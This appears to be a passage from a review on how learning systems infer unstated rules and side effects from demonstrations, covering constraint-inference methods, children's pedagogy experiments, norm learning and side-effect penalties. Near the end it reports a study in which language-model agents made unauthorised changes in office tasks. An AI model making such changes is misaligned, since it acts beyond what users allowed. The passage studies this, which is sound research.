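*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a mixture of unlabelled recordings. The designer sets the number of types of demonstrator, and the method repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each recording came from each type.
2. Adjust each type's share of the recordings, and its preferences, to fit the recordings that probably belong to it.
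3. Ban the unvisited state that most increases the likelihood of all the recordings together, and continue until the gain is too small.

The researchers tested this on small grids of grass, rock, water and plain ground, with water as the forbidden terrain. Two types of simulated walker, one preferring grass and the other rock, each contributed ten recordings. The method marked the water as forbidden, but also several ordinary tiles that neither type had visited. The water was physically impassable, so the method had identified something the walkers could not do rather than a rule they could have broken.

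The learned preferences also included a dislike of water for both types, so the model accounts for the same avoidance twice, as a preference and as a constraint. The recordings alone don't determine how much of the avoidance is due to each, which matters if the next walker is a robot that can cross water.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the method's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' loop. One wrong tile out of 25 adds 0.04, so the new method got less than one tile wrong on average. But its ability to separate the two types explains little of this advantage. In 50 further trials with mixed recordings, the full version had an error of 0.0233 and a version that assumed a single type had an error of 0.0267, with a standard deviation between trials of more than 0.03 for both. The full version fitted the recordings slightly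 better and found 95.5 per cent of the forbidden states, compared with 93.5 per cent for the simpler version. Both wrongly banned about 2 per cent of permitted states.

### Learning to act safely without inferring a constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros avoid the question of which constraint explains the recordings. Their method, SafeQIL, assumes an observable task reward and learns a policy directly. A classifier estimates the probability φ(s) that a state resembles those in the demonstrations, and each step then earns

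φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × ln φ(s)

The agent earns roughly the task reward in familiar states, but the logarithm becomes a large penalty in unfamiliar ones. The method also caps the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state at the value of the closest demonstrated step, so that a rewarding shortcut through unfamiliar states is not rated above what the demonstrator did.

They tested SafeQIL with the same kind of violation-free keyboard demonstrations they had used to retest Anwar and colleagues' loop. The table compares the human demonstrators' reward with the results of SafeQIL and of its base algorithm trained without any constraint.

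| Task | Human reward | Unconstrained reward | Unconstrained cost | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 11.4 | 27.5 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 34.2 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 | 58.8 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 | 19.5 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 70.1 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 | 1.5 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 57.2 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on all four tasks, by 30 to 93 per cent, but matched the human reward only on the boundary task. VICRL had a lower cost on the last two tasks but much worse rewards, of −14.1 and −9.1. The limit on unfamiliar actions seems to make training more consistent rather than safer on average. Without it, the cost on the obstacle task was 29.0 instead of 34.2, but the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 14.0.

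Forgone gains are also hard to measure from the human scores. On the obstacle task, people earned 16 points less than the unconstrained agent, partly because they avoided obstacles and perhaps partly because they steered with a keyboard. A learner that attributed the whole difference to constraints would infer rules that the demonstrators didn't have. On the pushing task, people earned more than the unconstrained agent, so comparing the scores would reveal no forgone gain, even though people were avoiding hazards there too.

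### What the recorder leaves out

Even a perfect demonstrator can mislead a learner if somebody selects the recordings. The appendix in which Scobee and Sastry assume that nobody keeps the runs that bad luck spoiled also gives formulas for how the remaining runs would look. Let p(a) be the probability that action a leads to a result that the recorder discards. In the remaining recordings, every other outcome of a looks more likely than it is by a factor of 1/(1 − p(a)), and the action itself seems to have the probability

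π′(a) = π(a)(1 − p(a)) / Σ_b π(b)(1 − p(b))

where the sum covers all the available actions b.

Suppose a friend carries plates in a stack on half of all trips and one at a time on the rest. Three in ten stacked trips end with a broken plate, and the recorder deletes those. Out of 100 trips, 35 stacked and 50 one-at a-time trips remain. The deletions lower the share of stacked trips only slightly, from 50 to 41 per cent, but they remove every recording of a stack falling. Some methods, including that of Zhang and colleagues, learn how the world behaves from safe demonstrations alone, and from these recordings they would learn that stacking plates carries no risk.

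When an editor deletes every recording of a tossed plate, the absence of tossed plates is no evidence of a rule, but most editing is less thorough. If people under no rule toss plates with probability q, and the recorder deletes each such recording with probability e, the share of surviving recordings with a tossed plate is

q(1 − e) / (1 − qe)

For q = 0.5 and e = 0.9, this is 9 per cent. Ten recordings without a tossed plate then give a likelihood ratio of 2.6 in favour of a rule, compared with 1,024 for a learner that does not account for the deletions. If an editor instead cuts nine in ten tossing scenes but keeps the rest of each recording, the ratio is 1.7.

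The same calculation applies to harmless acts that are dull to watch. Cooks wait for water to boil, check their phones and wipe the counter, and an editor may cut nearly all of this footage. A learner that treats the edited video as a complete recording could infer a rule against checking phones.

Knowing why someone deleted a recording can help the learner. If the recorder notes that 15 of 100 trips are missing because a plate broke, the learner can correct its estimates and also has good reason to think that somebody minds broken plates. This evidence comes from the recorder, not from anything the friend avoided. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues also discards recordings for a known reason, since by default it checks every run against the true rule and keeps only those that comply. Someone who films household chores can't run this check unless they already know the rule.

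A recording can also leave out the reason for a choice. Suppose the friend walks round the far side of the table because there is a puddle on the near side, just outside the picture. The learner's map shows a dry floor and a shorter way, so the detour looks like evidence of a ban. More recordings from that afternoon will strengthen the mistake. A recording from the next day, when the floor is dry and the friend takes the short way, would correct it.

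## How people read omissions as prohibitions

When an editor cuts dull or embarrassing scenes, the recording becomes less informative about rules. A teacher also chooses what to show, but tries to pass on everything that matters, so the teacher's omissions become more informative. If a friend clears the table without ever using the dishwasher, there could be many reasons. But if the friend is teaching a guest how to clear the table, the guest may well conclude that the dishwasher is broken or off limits.

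### A lesson about one function

In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested whether young children draw this kind of conclusion. They gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. Pulling out a yellow tube made a squeak, a concealed button lit up a blue tube, a pad played music, and two black tubes contained mirrors.

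An adult told 25 children that she would show them how her toy worked, then demonstrated that it squeaked. Another 20 got the same lesson, but the adult left right after the demonstration, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With 20 more, she claimed to have just found the toy and made it squeak as if by accident. The last 20 saw no function. The adult then invited every child to play with the toy and work out what it did.

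| What the adult did | Playing time | Different actions tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then left abruptly | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.3 |
| Squeaked the toy by accident | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.2 |
| Showed no function | 206 s | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had the full lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. They differed statistically significantly from the other groups combined on every measure, but this doesn't show that the other groups behaved alike. The children whose teacher left abruptly spent 53 per cent of their time on the squeaker, halfway between the full-lesson and accident groups, so some of them may still have treated the lesson as complete.

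### Why a teacher's silence is informative

Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result with a model of a learner and a teacher who reason about each other. Let d be a demonstration and h a hypothesis about the toy. Then

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P_learner(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first line is Bayes' theorem. The second means that the teacher favours demonstrations that lead the learner to believe the truth.

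Suppose a child knows that a toy squeaks and gives a 50 per cent probability that it also lights up. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. If someone squeaks the toy for no particular reason, the child learns nothing about the light, so its probability stays at 50 per cent. If someone shows both functions, it rises to 100.
2. A teacher whose toy does light up can show the squeak alone, which leaves the child 50 per cent sure of the truth, or both functions, which makes the child certain. Choosing in proportion to these numbers, she shows both two times in three.
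3. A child who understands this and sees only the squeak lowers the probability of the light to 25 per cent.

If the teacher allows for the child's new reasoning, and the child allows for that in turn, the probability falls to about 17 per cent. Further rounds of this reasoning lower it to 12.5 per cent and then towards zero.

The likelihood ratio applies again here. If the toy has a light, the chance q that the teacher demonstrates it is 2/3 after one round of reasoning, so not seeing one demonstrated has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of there being no light. For someone playing with the toy for fun, q depends on whether they like lights. A single lesson can therefore be as informative as many recordings of someone who isn't teaching.

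The stronger inference also assumes that the demonstrator knows the options and chooses what to show for the learner's benefit. An adult who has just found the toy doesn't know the options, and one who has to leave may not have shown everything she meant to. The friend on the earlier recordings was clearing a table rather than teaching, so a learner can't assume the friend would have shown every permitted way to do it.

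### Overheard lessons

Teachers also adapt a lesson to the learner. In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues assigned 64 preschoolers to one of four demonstrations of the squeak. The adult taught the child directly, taught another child about two metres away, taught the child's parent at the same distance, or said aloud to herself that she liked making the toy squeak.

| Demonstration | Different actions tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
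|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson to the child | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Lesson to another child | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Lesson to the parent | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| Adult amusing herself | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

A lesson to another child limited children's exploration much as a direct lesson did, but a lesson to a parent did not. This fits the model if children assume that another child knows roughly what they know, and so needs the same lesson. A parent might already know about the music and the light. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule out the simpler explanation that children paid less attention to a lesson given to their own parent, though they learned about the squeak equally well in both cases.

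The adult who amused herself is the closest match to an ordinary demonstration. She acted deliberately and the children could see what she enjoyed, yet they then explored widely. They seem to have drawn no strong conclusion from what she didn't do. Under the likelihood account they had little reason to, since she gave up nothing by leaving the other functions alone.

These experiments measured what children did with a toy, which leaves two explanations open. The children may have believed that the toy had no other functions, which is how Bonawitz and colleagues interpret the results, or they may have thought that squeaking it was the proper way to play. Only in the second case would they have read the omission as a prohibition, or something close to one. The children were invited to find out how the toy worked, which is some evidence against that explanation. The effect may also depend on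 the setting, since an online version of the task did not produce it.

### Teachers who leave things out

If children expect a teacher to show everything, they should think less of one who doesn't. In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) found that 6- and 7-year-olds do think less of such a teacher. According to MIT News' *The whole truth*, children first explored a toy until they had found all its functions. One group's toy had a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music, while the other group's was nearly identical but had only the wind-up mechanism. A puppet then taught a second puppet about the toy and showed only the wind-up mechanism.

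Gweon and Asaba's *Order Matters* (2018) had two groups of children watch the same lesson, in which a teacher showed one function of a toy. Children who knew he had left out three other functions rated him about 1.1 standard deviations lower than the other group did. In a second experiment, the teacher then showed one function of a new toy. Six-year-olds who knew he had left functions out before explored the new toy more broadly. They apparently expected this teacher to show less, and so gave less weight to his omissions.

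Gweon and Asaba repeated the rating task with videos, and each child rated both an informative teacher and an underinformative one on a scale from 0 to 20. The 28 children aged 6 and 7 rated the informative teacher 15.3 on average and the underinformative one 8.3, whichever teacher they saw first. Most of those who explained their ratings mentioned the number of functions or how complete the lesson was.

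The order in which 64 children aged 4 and 5 saw the two teachers affected their ratings. Children who saw the informative teacher first rated that teacher about 17.0 on average and the underinformative teacher about 10.9. Children who saw the underinformative teacher first rated the two almost equally, at 15.9 for the informative teacher and 15.4 for the underinformative one. The researchers had excluded another 34 children because they didn't rate a teacher who misnamed everyday objects below one who named them correctly. Including those children didn't change the pattern.

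A separate group gave a low rating to a teacher who misnamed objects, so the younger children were not simply generous to whoever came first. Another 18 children first rated a different kind of good teacher, one who named objects correctly, and they still failed to mark down the underinformative teacher. But when 32 four-year-olds watched both toy teachers and then chose the better one, 23 picked the informative teacher.

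Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children have trouble imagining a fuller lesson than the teacher gave, unless they have just seen one. They point to a similar pattern in language. When asked to find "a friend with glasses", 3-year-olds choose a face with only glasses over one with glasses and a top hat, so they treat the unmentioned hat as absent. Yet many children under six accept the sentence "the boy ate some cookies" when he ate them all. Four-year-olds also accept "the cat and the cow are sleeping" when a dog is asleep too, but reject it if it begins with "only".

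To infer something from an omission, people therefore need to compare what the person did with what they might have done instead, and they don't always do this unprompted. A constraint learner has similar trouble when its model leaves out an option.

The teacher's knowledge matters too. The psychologist Melissa Koenig, who was not involved in the 2014 study, asked in the MIT News article whether children can distinguish a teacher who doesn't know about a function from one who means to mislead. *Not by number alone* examines a related question in adults, using a model that rates a teacher by how carefully he chose his demonstrations given what he knew. Across 15 conditions, adults' ratings depended on the value of the functions he taught as well as their number. Leaving out a function that hardly anyone would want is weaker evidence of a bad teacher, much as not doing something that would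 gain nothing is weaker evidence of a rule.

### Permitted unless forbidden, or the reverse

When someone teaches rules, learners can take an omission to mean that something is forbidden or that it is allowed, depending on whether the teacher is presenting what is permitted or what is prohibited. Suppose a host shows a guest how to clean a delicate pan, first with a sponge and then with a soft brush. The guest will probably infer that a metal scourer is forbidden. If the host instead lists the things that must not go in the dishwasher, and the pan isn't among them, the guest will infer that the pan may go in. In both cases, the guest assumes that what the host showed or listed is complete.

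An observer can assume that an unmentioned act is allowed until something shows that it is forbidden (default permission), or forbidden until something shows that it is allowed (default prohibition). A teacher often makes clear which default applies, but a person who is just doing a chore doesn't list what is allowed or what is forbidden, so the observer has to choose a default. Among the constraint learners, Lindner and colleagues' method defaults to prohibition and Yue and colleagues' to permission.

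A Bayesian learner's default is the probability it gives a rule before seeing any demonstrations, so two people with different defaults can agree about how surprising an omission is and still disagree about whether the act is allowed.

Examples can also show how far a rule extends, if someone chose them to illustrate it. Suppose a kitchen contains 40 breakable things, 10 of them glasses, and the host gives three examples of what must not go in the dishwasher, all of them glasses. If the rule covered everything breakable and the host picked each example at random from what it covers, all three would be glasses only one time in 64. If the rule covered only glasses, all three would have to be glasses. The absence of plates and bowls therefore favors the narrower rule by a likelihood ratio of 64. If the host mentioned glasses only because she was holding some, the ratio is 1.

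Such calculations may not capture everything people do. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello reported in 2011 that young children can see a novel action as the right way to act even when nobody has taught it to them or said what one should do. On the likelihood account, this would be justified only if the children already expected the actions they see to follow norms, because otherwise seeing one way to do something is weak evidence against the other ways.

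### Learning a group's rules from its members

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built artificial agents that assume others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. Each agent tries to infer those norms from what the others do. Assuming the norms are shared lets it pool evidence from agents with different roles.

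The agents live in a simulated world where they earn reward by eating apples. Apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby or when the river is dirty. Some norms are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and others are obligations. For example, an agent with the role of cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps after it becomes more than 30 per cent dirty.

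The learner has a list of 68 possible norms and starts with a probability of 5 per cent for each, which is a form of default permission. After every action it observes, it updates each norm v separately:

new P(v) ∝ P(action | v) × old P(v)

P(action | v) ∝ exp(Q(action, v))

Here Q is the total reward an agent could expect after the action if v were the only norm in force. The second line applies the noisily optimal model to single actions. Breaking a norm lowers Q, so when an agent passes up easy apples on a neighbour's land, this raises the learner's estimate of the probability that the territory norm exists. The learner starts to obey a norm when its probability reaches 95 per cent. Reaching that level from 5 per cent requires a combined likelihood ratio of 361.

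In the main test, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, with 13 runs for each condition. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. But the learner started with an accurate model of the world and a short list of possible norms that included the correct ones, and the earlier methods had neither.

### Norms that the learner got wrong

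The learner also inferred many norms that nobody followed. In the table, recall is the share of real norms that the learner inferred, and precision is the share of inferred norms that were real. The last column is a rough estimate based on average recall and average precision.

| Norms in force | Recall after 300 steps | Precision after 300 steps | False norms learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% | about 9 |
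| 2 | 82% | 12% | about 12 |
| 3 | 83% | 18% | about 11 |
| 4 | 83% | 22% | about 12 |
| 5 | 83% | 32% | about 9 |

With five norms in force, recall rose from 25 to 83 per cent between step 75 and step 300, but precision fell from 47 to 32 per cent, so more observation led to a larger share of false norms among those inferred. In Scobee and Sastry's grid experiment, by contrast, more demonstrations reduced the share of false constraints.

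Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main reasons when they inspected the runs. One is that the learner mistook situations that never occurred for situations the agents were avoiding. For instance, it inferred that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty. The river never got that dirty, because the agents cleaned it regularly. Since they never had a chance to break such a norm, their behaviour should have provided no evidence for it. A possible explanation is that the learner's predictions take future consequences into account. An agent that would have to stop moving if the river got too dirty has a reason to keep it clean, so ordinary cleaning could look like obedience to the imaginary norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" and connect them with the way people overgeneralise norms, citing a 2016 paper by Nichols and colleagues.

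The other reason is that the learner updates the probability of each norm separately. Suppose either of two norms would make the observed behaviour 1,000 times more likely, and having both adds nothing. Separate updates raise each norm's probability from 5 to 98 per cent, so the learner adopts both. If it considered them together, it would give each a probability of about 51 per cent and adopt neither, because either norm alone would explain the behaviour. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan chose separate updates because 68 norms have far too many possible combinations to check.

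The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers were obliged to pay the cleaners in apples, but a farmer had to chase a cleaner around the map to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 40 per cent. It could not represent a farmer trying to pay, so it treated failure as evidence that no obligation existed. A person watching the chase would probably have understood that the farmer was trying to pay. People also react when someone breaks a rule, and these agents did not. As Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out, punishment and approval are also evidence that a norm exists, and they can reveal rules that cannot be inferred from omissions.

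### Rules that become real

The researchers also replaced agents over time with newcomers that had to learn the norms from those already there. A prohibition on overharvesting apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. A newcomer could learn a role's obligations only from the one other agent in that role, and only when the occasion for them arose. Agents in this test also switched every ten steps between the norms they were trying out, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which left newcomers even less to learn from.

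In a final experiment, three agents started with no established norms. Each tried out norms it considered possible and watched the others, and over 300 steps they converged on shared beliefs. Some of the norms were useful, such as cleaning a dirty river, but many served no purpose. One of these, which emerged in about 6 of the 13 runs, prohibited moving while facing east. The appendix gives its frequency as "0.46%", but with so few runs this must mean a proportion of 0.46.

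In this group, a norm that an agent wrongly infers from an omission can become a real one. If one agent happens not to move while facing east, another may infer a norm and start to comply, which gives the first agent evidence for the same norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the useless norms persisted because the agents disliked breaking any norm they believed in, whether or not it did any good. A robot that learns from recordings can't affect what the people in them did, so its mistaken prohibitions stay mistaken, but a robot that lives with a family might avoid the top shelf and lead them to avoid it too.

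## From inferred prohibitions to avoided side effects

A robot could learn every rule its demonstrators obeyed and still cause side effects they would mind. For demonstrations to show that people want to avoid a harm, somebody must have had a reason and a chance to cause it and chosen not to, and many harms don't meet these conditions.

### Four classes of side effect

The demonstrator avoided some harms even though causing them would have been useful. Tossing the plates would have saved the friend time, and because the friend gave up that time saving, a constraint learner can infer the rule against tossing them.

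Causing some other harms would not have helped the demonstrator. The friend had no reason to unplug the freezer while clearing the table, so recordings in which it stays plugged in have a likelihood ratio of about 1. But a robot that later vacuums the kitchen may need the socket. A recording of a different chore would help, such as one in which a person with a vacuum cleaner walks past the freezer to a socket further away.

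A machine that is stronger, faster or built differently than a person can cause harms that a person can't. A powerful robot could tip up the table and slide everything into a crate, and an office program could email every customer within seconds. The people in the recordings never had the opportunity to do either. The lorry's weak brakes made the learned constraint too strict for a car, but in these cases the demonstrator's limits prevent the rule from being learned at all.

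Finally, demonstrators cause some harms without noticing. Suppose the friend pours hot fat down the sink after every meal, and the pipe blocks three weeks later. The recordings contain the act, so a learner that infers hard constraints discards any ban on it. More recordings make the learner more confident that pouring fat down the sink is fine.

### Reading preferences from the state of a room

People's past behaviour can leave evidence of what they want even when nobody recorded it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer people's preferences from the state in which a robot finds their surroundings. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the direct path. The robot has never watched her, but she has been walking about the room for some time and the vase is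 still intact. If she didn't mind breaking it, she probably would have by now.

Let s₀ be the state the robot finds, and s₋T the state T steps earlier. The reward of a state is θ · f(s), where f(s) lists features such as the number of broken vases and θ gives each feature a weight. The robot assumes that Alice follows the noisily optimal model in its causal-entropy form, which gives her a policy π for each θ. A possible past ξ is a sequence of states and actions that leads from s₋T to s₀, and its probability is

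p(ξ | θ) = p(s₋T) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The robot saw none of this, so it adds up all the pasts that could have produced the present state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(ξ | θ), over every past ξ that ends in s₀

The algorithm then searches for the weights θ that make s₀ most likely, starting from a prior distribution over them. For each past, it computes how θ would have to change to make that past more likely. It then averages these changes, weighting each by the probability of its past given s₀ and the current θ. It computes this average one time step at a time, so it never has to list the pasts. Shah and colleagues call the method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP).

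Each crossing that left the vase intact is the same kind of evidence as a recorded chore in which nobody tossed a plate, but here the robot has to guess how many crossings there were.

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the robot misjudges the length of the past. If it assumed too short a past, it did worse, because one or two actions are compatible with many goals. If it assumed too long a past, it still tended to learn correctly what not to do, but it underestimated how much Alice cared about her tasks, because two apples in a basket after 100 steps suggest little interest in apples.

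A single look at a room also gives the robot information only about actions that would leave a lasting trace. A broken vase stays broken, so an intact one is evidence about every earlier crossing. Walking on the carpet leaves no mark, so an unmarked carpet gives the robot almost no information about whether Alice allows walking there.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

Shah and colleagues built five grid worlds in which the stated reward leaves out something that matters. They compared RLSP, in which the robot acts on a weighted sum of the stated reward and the reward it has inferred, with three alternatives. The first follows the stated reward alone. The second adds a penalty for any change from the features of s₀. The third uses relative reachability, which penalises making states harder to reach.

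| World | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the stated reward includes the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
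| Train needs a battery, and the stated reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple world, the stated reward is zero, but RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted more apples.

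In the battery worlds, the train stops unless somebody puts in a new battery, and one of the two original batteries is already gone. When the stated reward didn't mention the train, both penalties treated using up the other battery as a side effect, so the train ran down. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so the robot fetched the battery. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, since that explains the missing one nearly as well. This mistake did no harm here, but a robot that acted on it elsewhere might get rid of batteries that nobody needed to use.

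In the far-away vase example, Alice had no reason to break the vase because her route went nowhere near it. RLSP therefore gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked straight through the vase. When Shah and colleagues told the robot nothing about where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the pasts it now considered began at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have broken the vase.

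They describe this improvement as counterintuitive, and it is also fragile. The robot credited Alice with avoiding a vase she had never come near. By the same reasoning, it might protect a cobweb there that she had not got round to sweeping up. It would also still fail to protect a vase in an attic that no plausible route passes through.

RLSP needs a model of how the world works and a set of features that might matter, and these tests supplied both. It also assumes that people have acted to make the world the way they like it. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but RLSP would not infer this because the oxygen is there in spite of what people do. The opposite problem arises when people cause damage without noticing. If Alice has already scratched the pan this way, the robot has some evidence that she doesn't mind scratches, even if she does.

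The follow-up *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah, Abbeel and Dragan, 2021) replaced the known dynamics and hand-written features with neural networks that work backwards from a state. Given a single state from a simulated robot performing a skill, the method could reproduce the skill. That is progress towards realistic environments, but learning a skill is a different problem from learning which side effects to avoid.

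### Penalising change without demonstrations

The two penalty methods spared the far-away vase because they don't depend on what Alice did. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the present state s with the state s′ that the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

penalty(s) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here x runs over all |S| states, and R(s, x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if x is reachable and 0 if it isn't, so the penalty is the share of states that the robot has made unreachable. Suppose a robot has ten possible positions in a room with one vase, which is either intact or broken. That makes 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only the ten with a broken vase, so the penalty is 0.5. Moving a chair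 has no penalty, because the robot can move it back.

The comparison with doing nothing explains the toy-train result. The train would have moved anyway, so the robot isn't penalised for the train's new position.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner introduced in 2018, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward for goal i that the robot could still earn after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

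penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The robot subtracts a scaled version of this penalty from its task reward. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to arrange flowers in the vase, open the window and light the lamp, worth 8, 5 and 4 points if the robot waits. Breaking the vase lowers the first to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the penalty is 8. Gaining an ability also counts, because the penalty uses the absolute value of each change. If fetching a ladder would raise the window goal from 5 to 7, the penalty is 2. This discourages the robot from gathering tools and access that its task doesn't need.

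In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli found that randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious and effective behaviour in small grid worlds, without anyone having to list everything people care about. Those worlds contained few things to damage, so most goals would have depended on those things. In a real house, a random goal is unlikely to depend on any particular vase.

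Both penalties can cover harms that nobody was tempted to cause and harms that only a machine could cause, which is where demonstrations are weakest. Shah and colleagues object that such approaches penalise all irreversible effects, including those that people want. Suppose a kitchen contains an intact egg and an intact vase. Each can be whole or broken, which gives four possible states. Cracking the egg makes two of them unreachable, and so does breaking the vase, so relative reachability penalises both actions equally. If breakfast is worth 5 points and a shortcut through the vase is worth 6, any penalty weight low enough to let the robot cook breakfast also lets it break the vase.

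The penalties can also be too lenient. A robot that reads the letters on the table and puts them back is not penalized, because it has made no state of the kitchen unreachable. Neither method will detect the fat in the pipe unless the robot's model of the kitchen includes the plumbing.

Demonstrations could correct some of the excess caution. If the friend cracks eggs on the recordings, a designer could remove the penalty for cracking eggs and keep it for everything else that is hard to undo. The recordings would be evidence of what is allowed, and they would count even if the friend gave up no gain and did not take the best route. But the same method would also remove the penalty for what the friend does with the fat.

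### Rewards written for a different setting

A designer can leave something out of a reward because it wasn't there when they wrote the reward. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the setting they had in mind. In its main example, the designer writes a reward for terrain that includes grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava.

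Let w be the weights the designer truly wants and w̃ the weights they wrote down. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ(w̃))

Here φ(w̃) contains the average feature totals, such as the number of steps taken on grass, for a robot that pursues w̃ in the test setting. Bayes' theorem then gives a distribution over w.

If there is no lava in the test setting, the lava total in φ(w̃) is zero whatever the designer writes, so the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the likelihood. After reading the reward, the robot is as unsure about lava as it was before. A robot that took the written reward literally would give lava a weight of zero and walk across it.

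Unlike both default readings of an omission, this leaves the robot uncertain whether lava is permitted or forbidden, so later evidence can move its belief either way. Until then, its behavior depends on how it plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw several possible weights from its distribution and choose the plan with the best worst case. Suppose crossing the lava saves 3 points, and the weight on the crossing might be −10, 0 or 10. At worst the crossing scores −7, so the robot goes round.

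A worst-case planner like this will avoid almost anything new if it has an alternative. In a home with a hundred objects the designer never thought of, it would behave much like a learner that bans everything untried, even though it doesn't believe any of those objects are forbidden.

### Belief and caution

A robot can thus avoid an act without believing that a rule forbids it. In the earlier calculation, after ten chores without a plate on the window sill, the probability that a rule forbids putting one there was only 1.1 per cent. Suppose that breaking such a rule would do 1,000 points of harm, perhaps because a plate could fall on a passer-by, and that using the sill gains 5 points. The expected harm is 0.011 × 1,000 = 11 points, so using the sill loses 6 points on average. The robot should therefore keep plates off the sill, even though the rule very probably does not exist.

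With a harm of 100 points, the expected loss is 1.1 and the robot should use the sill. The evidence and the belief are the same in both cases, which is a reason for the learner to report a probability and leave the decision to a separate step. If the learner recorded "plates on the sill are forbidden" as a precaution, the robot would still refuse when the gain was 50, and might wrongly conclude that a guest who put a plate there was breaking a rule.

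Asking can be better than either acting or refraining. If a question deducts 1 point for trying somebody's patience and the answer is reliable, the robot has a 98.9 per cent chance of then gaining 5 points. Asking therefore yields about 3.9 points on average, compared with zero for refraining.

The harm figure must come from a source other than the demonstrations. A gain the demonstrator gives up sets only a lower limit on the harm, and here the demonstrator gave up nothing by leaving the sill empty.

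Applying this caution everywhere has large drawbacks. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible acts, about 905 were missing from the recordings, and only 10 of those were forbidden. If each forbidden act did 1,000 points of harm and every act gained 5 points, refraining from all 905 would prevent 10,000 points of harm and give up about 4,500 points of benefit. If each forbidden act did only 100 points of harm, refraining would prevent 1,000 points and still give up about 4,500. Asking about every missing act would take about 905 questions, and about 895 of them would be about acts that were allowed.

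People who keep giving that answer may stop reading the questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. The rate may be high partly because most requests are harmless, but approving so many also gives users a reason to turn the prompts off.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the effect of telling three language models to confirm before acting in 115 office tasks. The instruction cut the number of runs with unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent, but it also reduced the share of goals the models met by 13 to 17 percentage points. Asking them to preview their changes in a structured form reduced that share by less, but it significantly reduced unauthorised changes for only one of the three models.

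### Language-model agents and unstated limits

Agents that run on language models start with far more background knowledge than the constraint learners. Their training text describes broken plates and deleted databases, so they can assign a familiar rule a high probability before they see any evidence. Researchers have tested how often this knowledge keeps the agents within limits that the user doesn't state.

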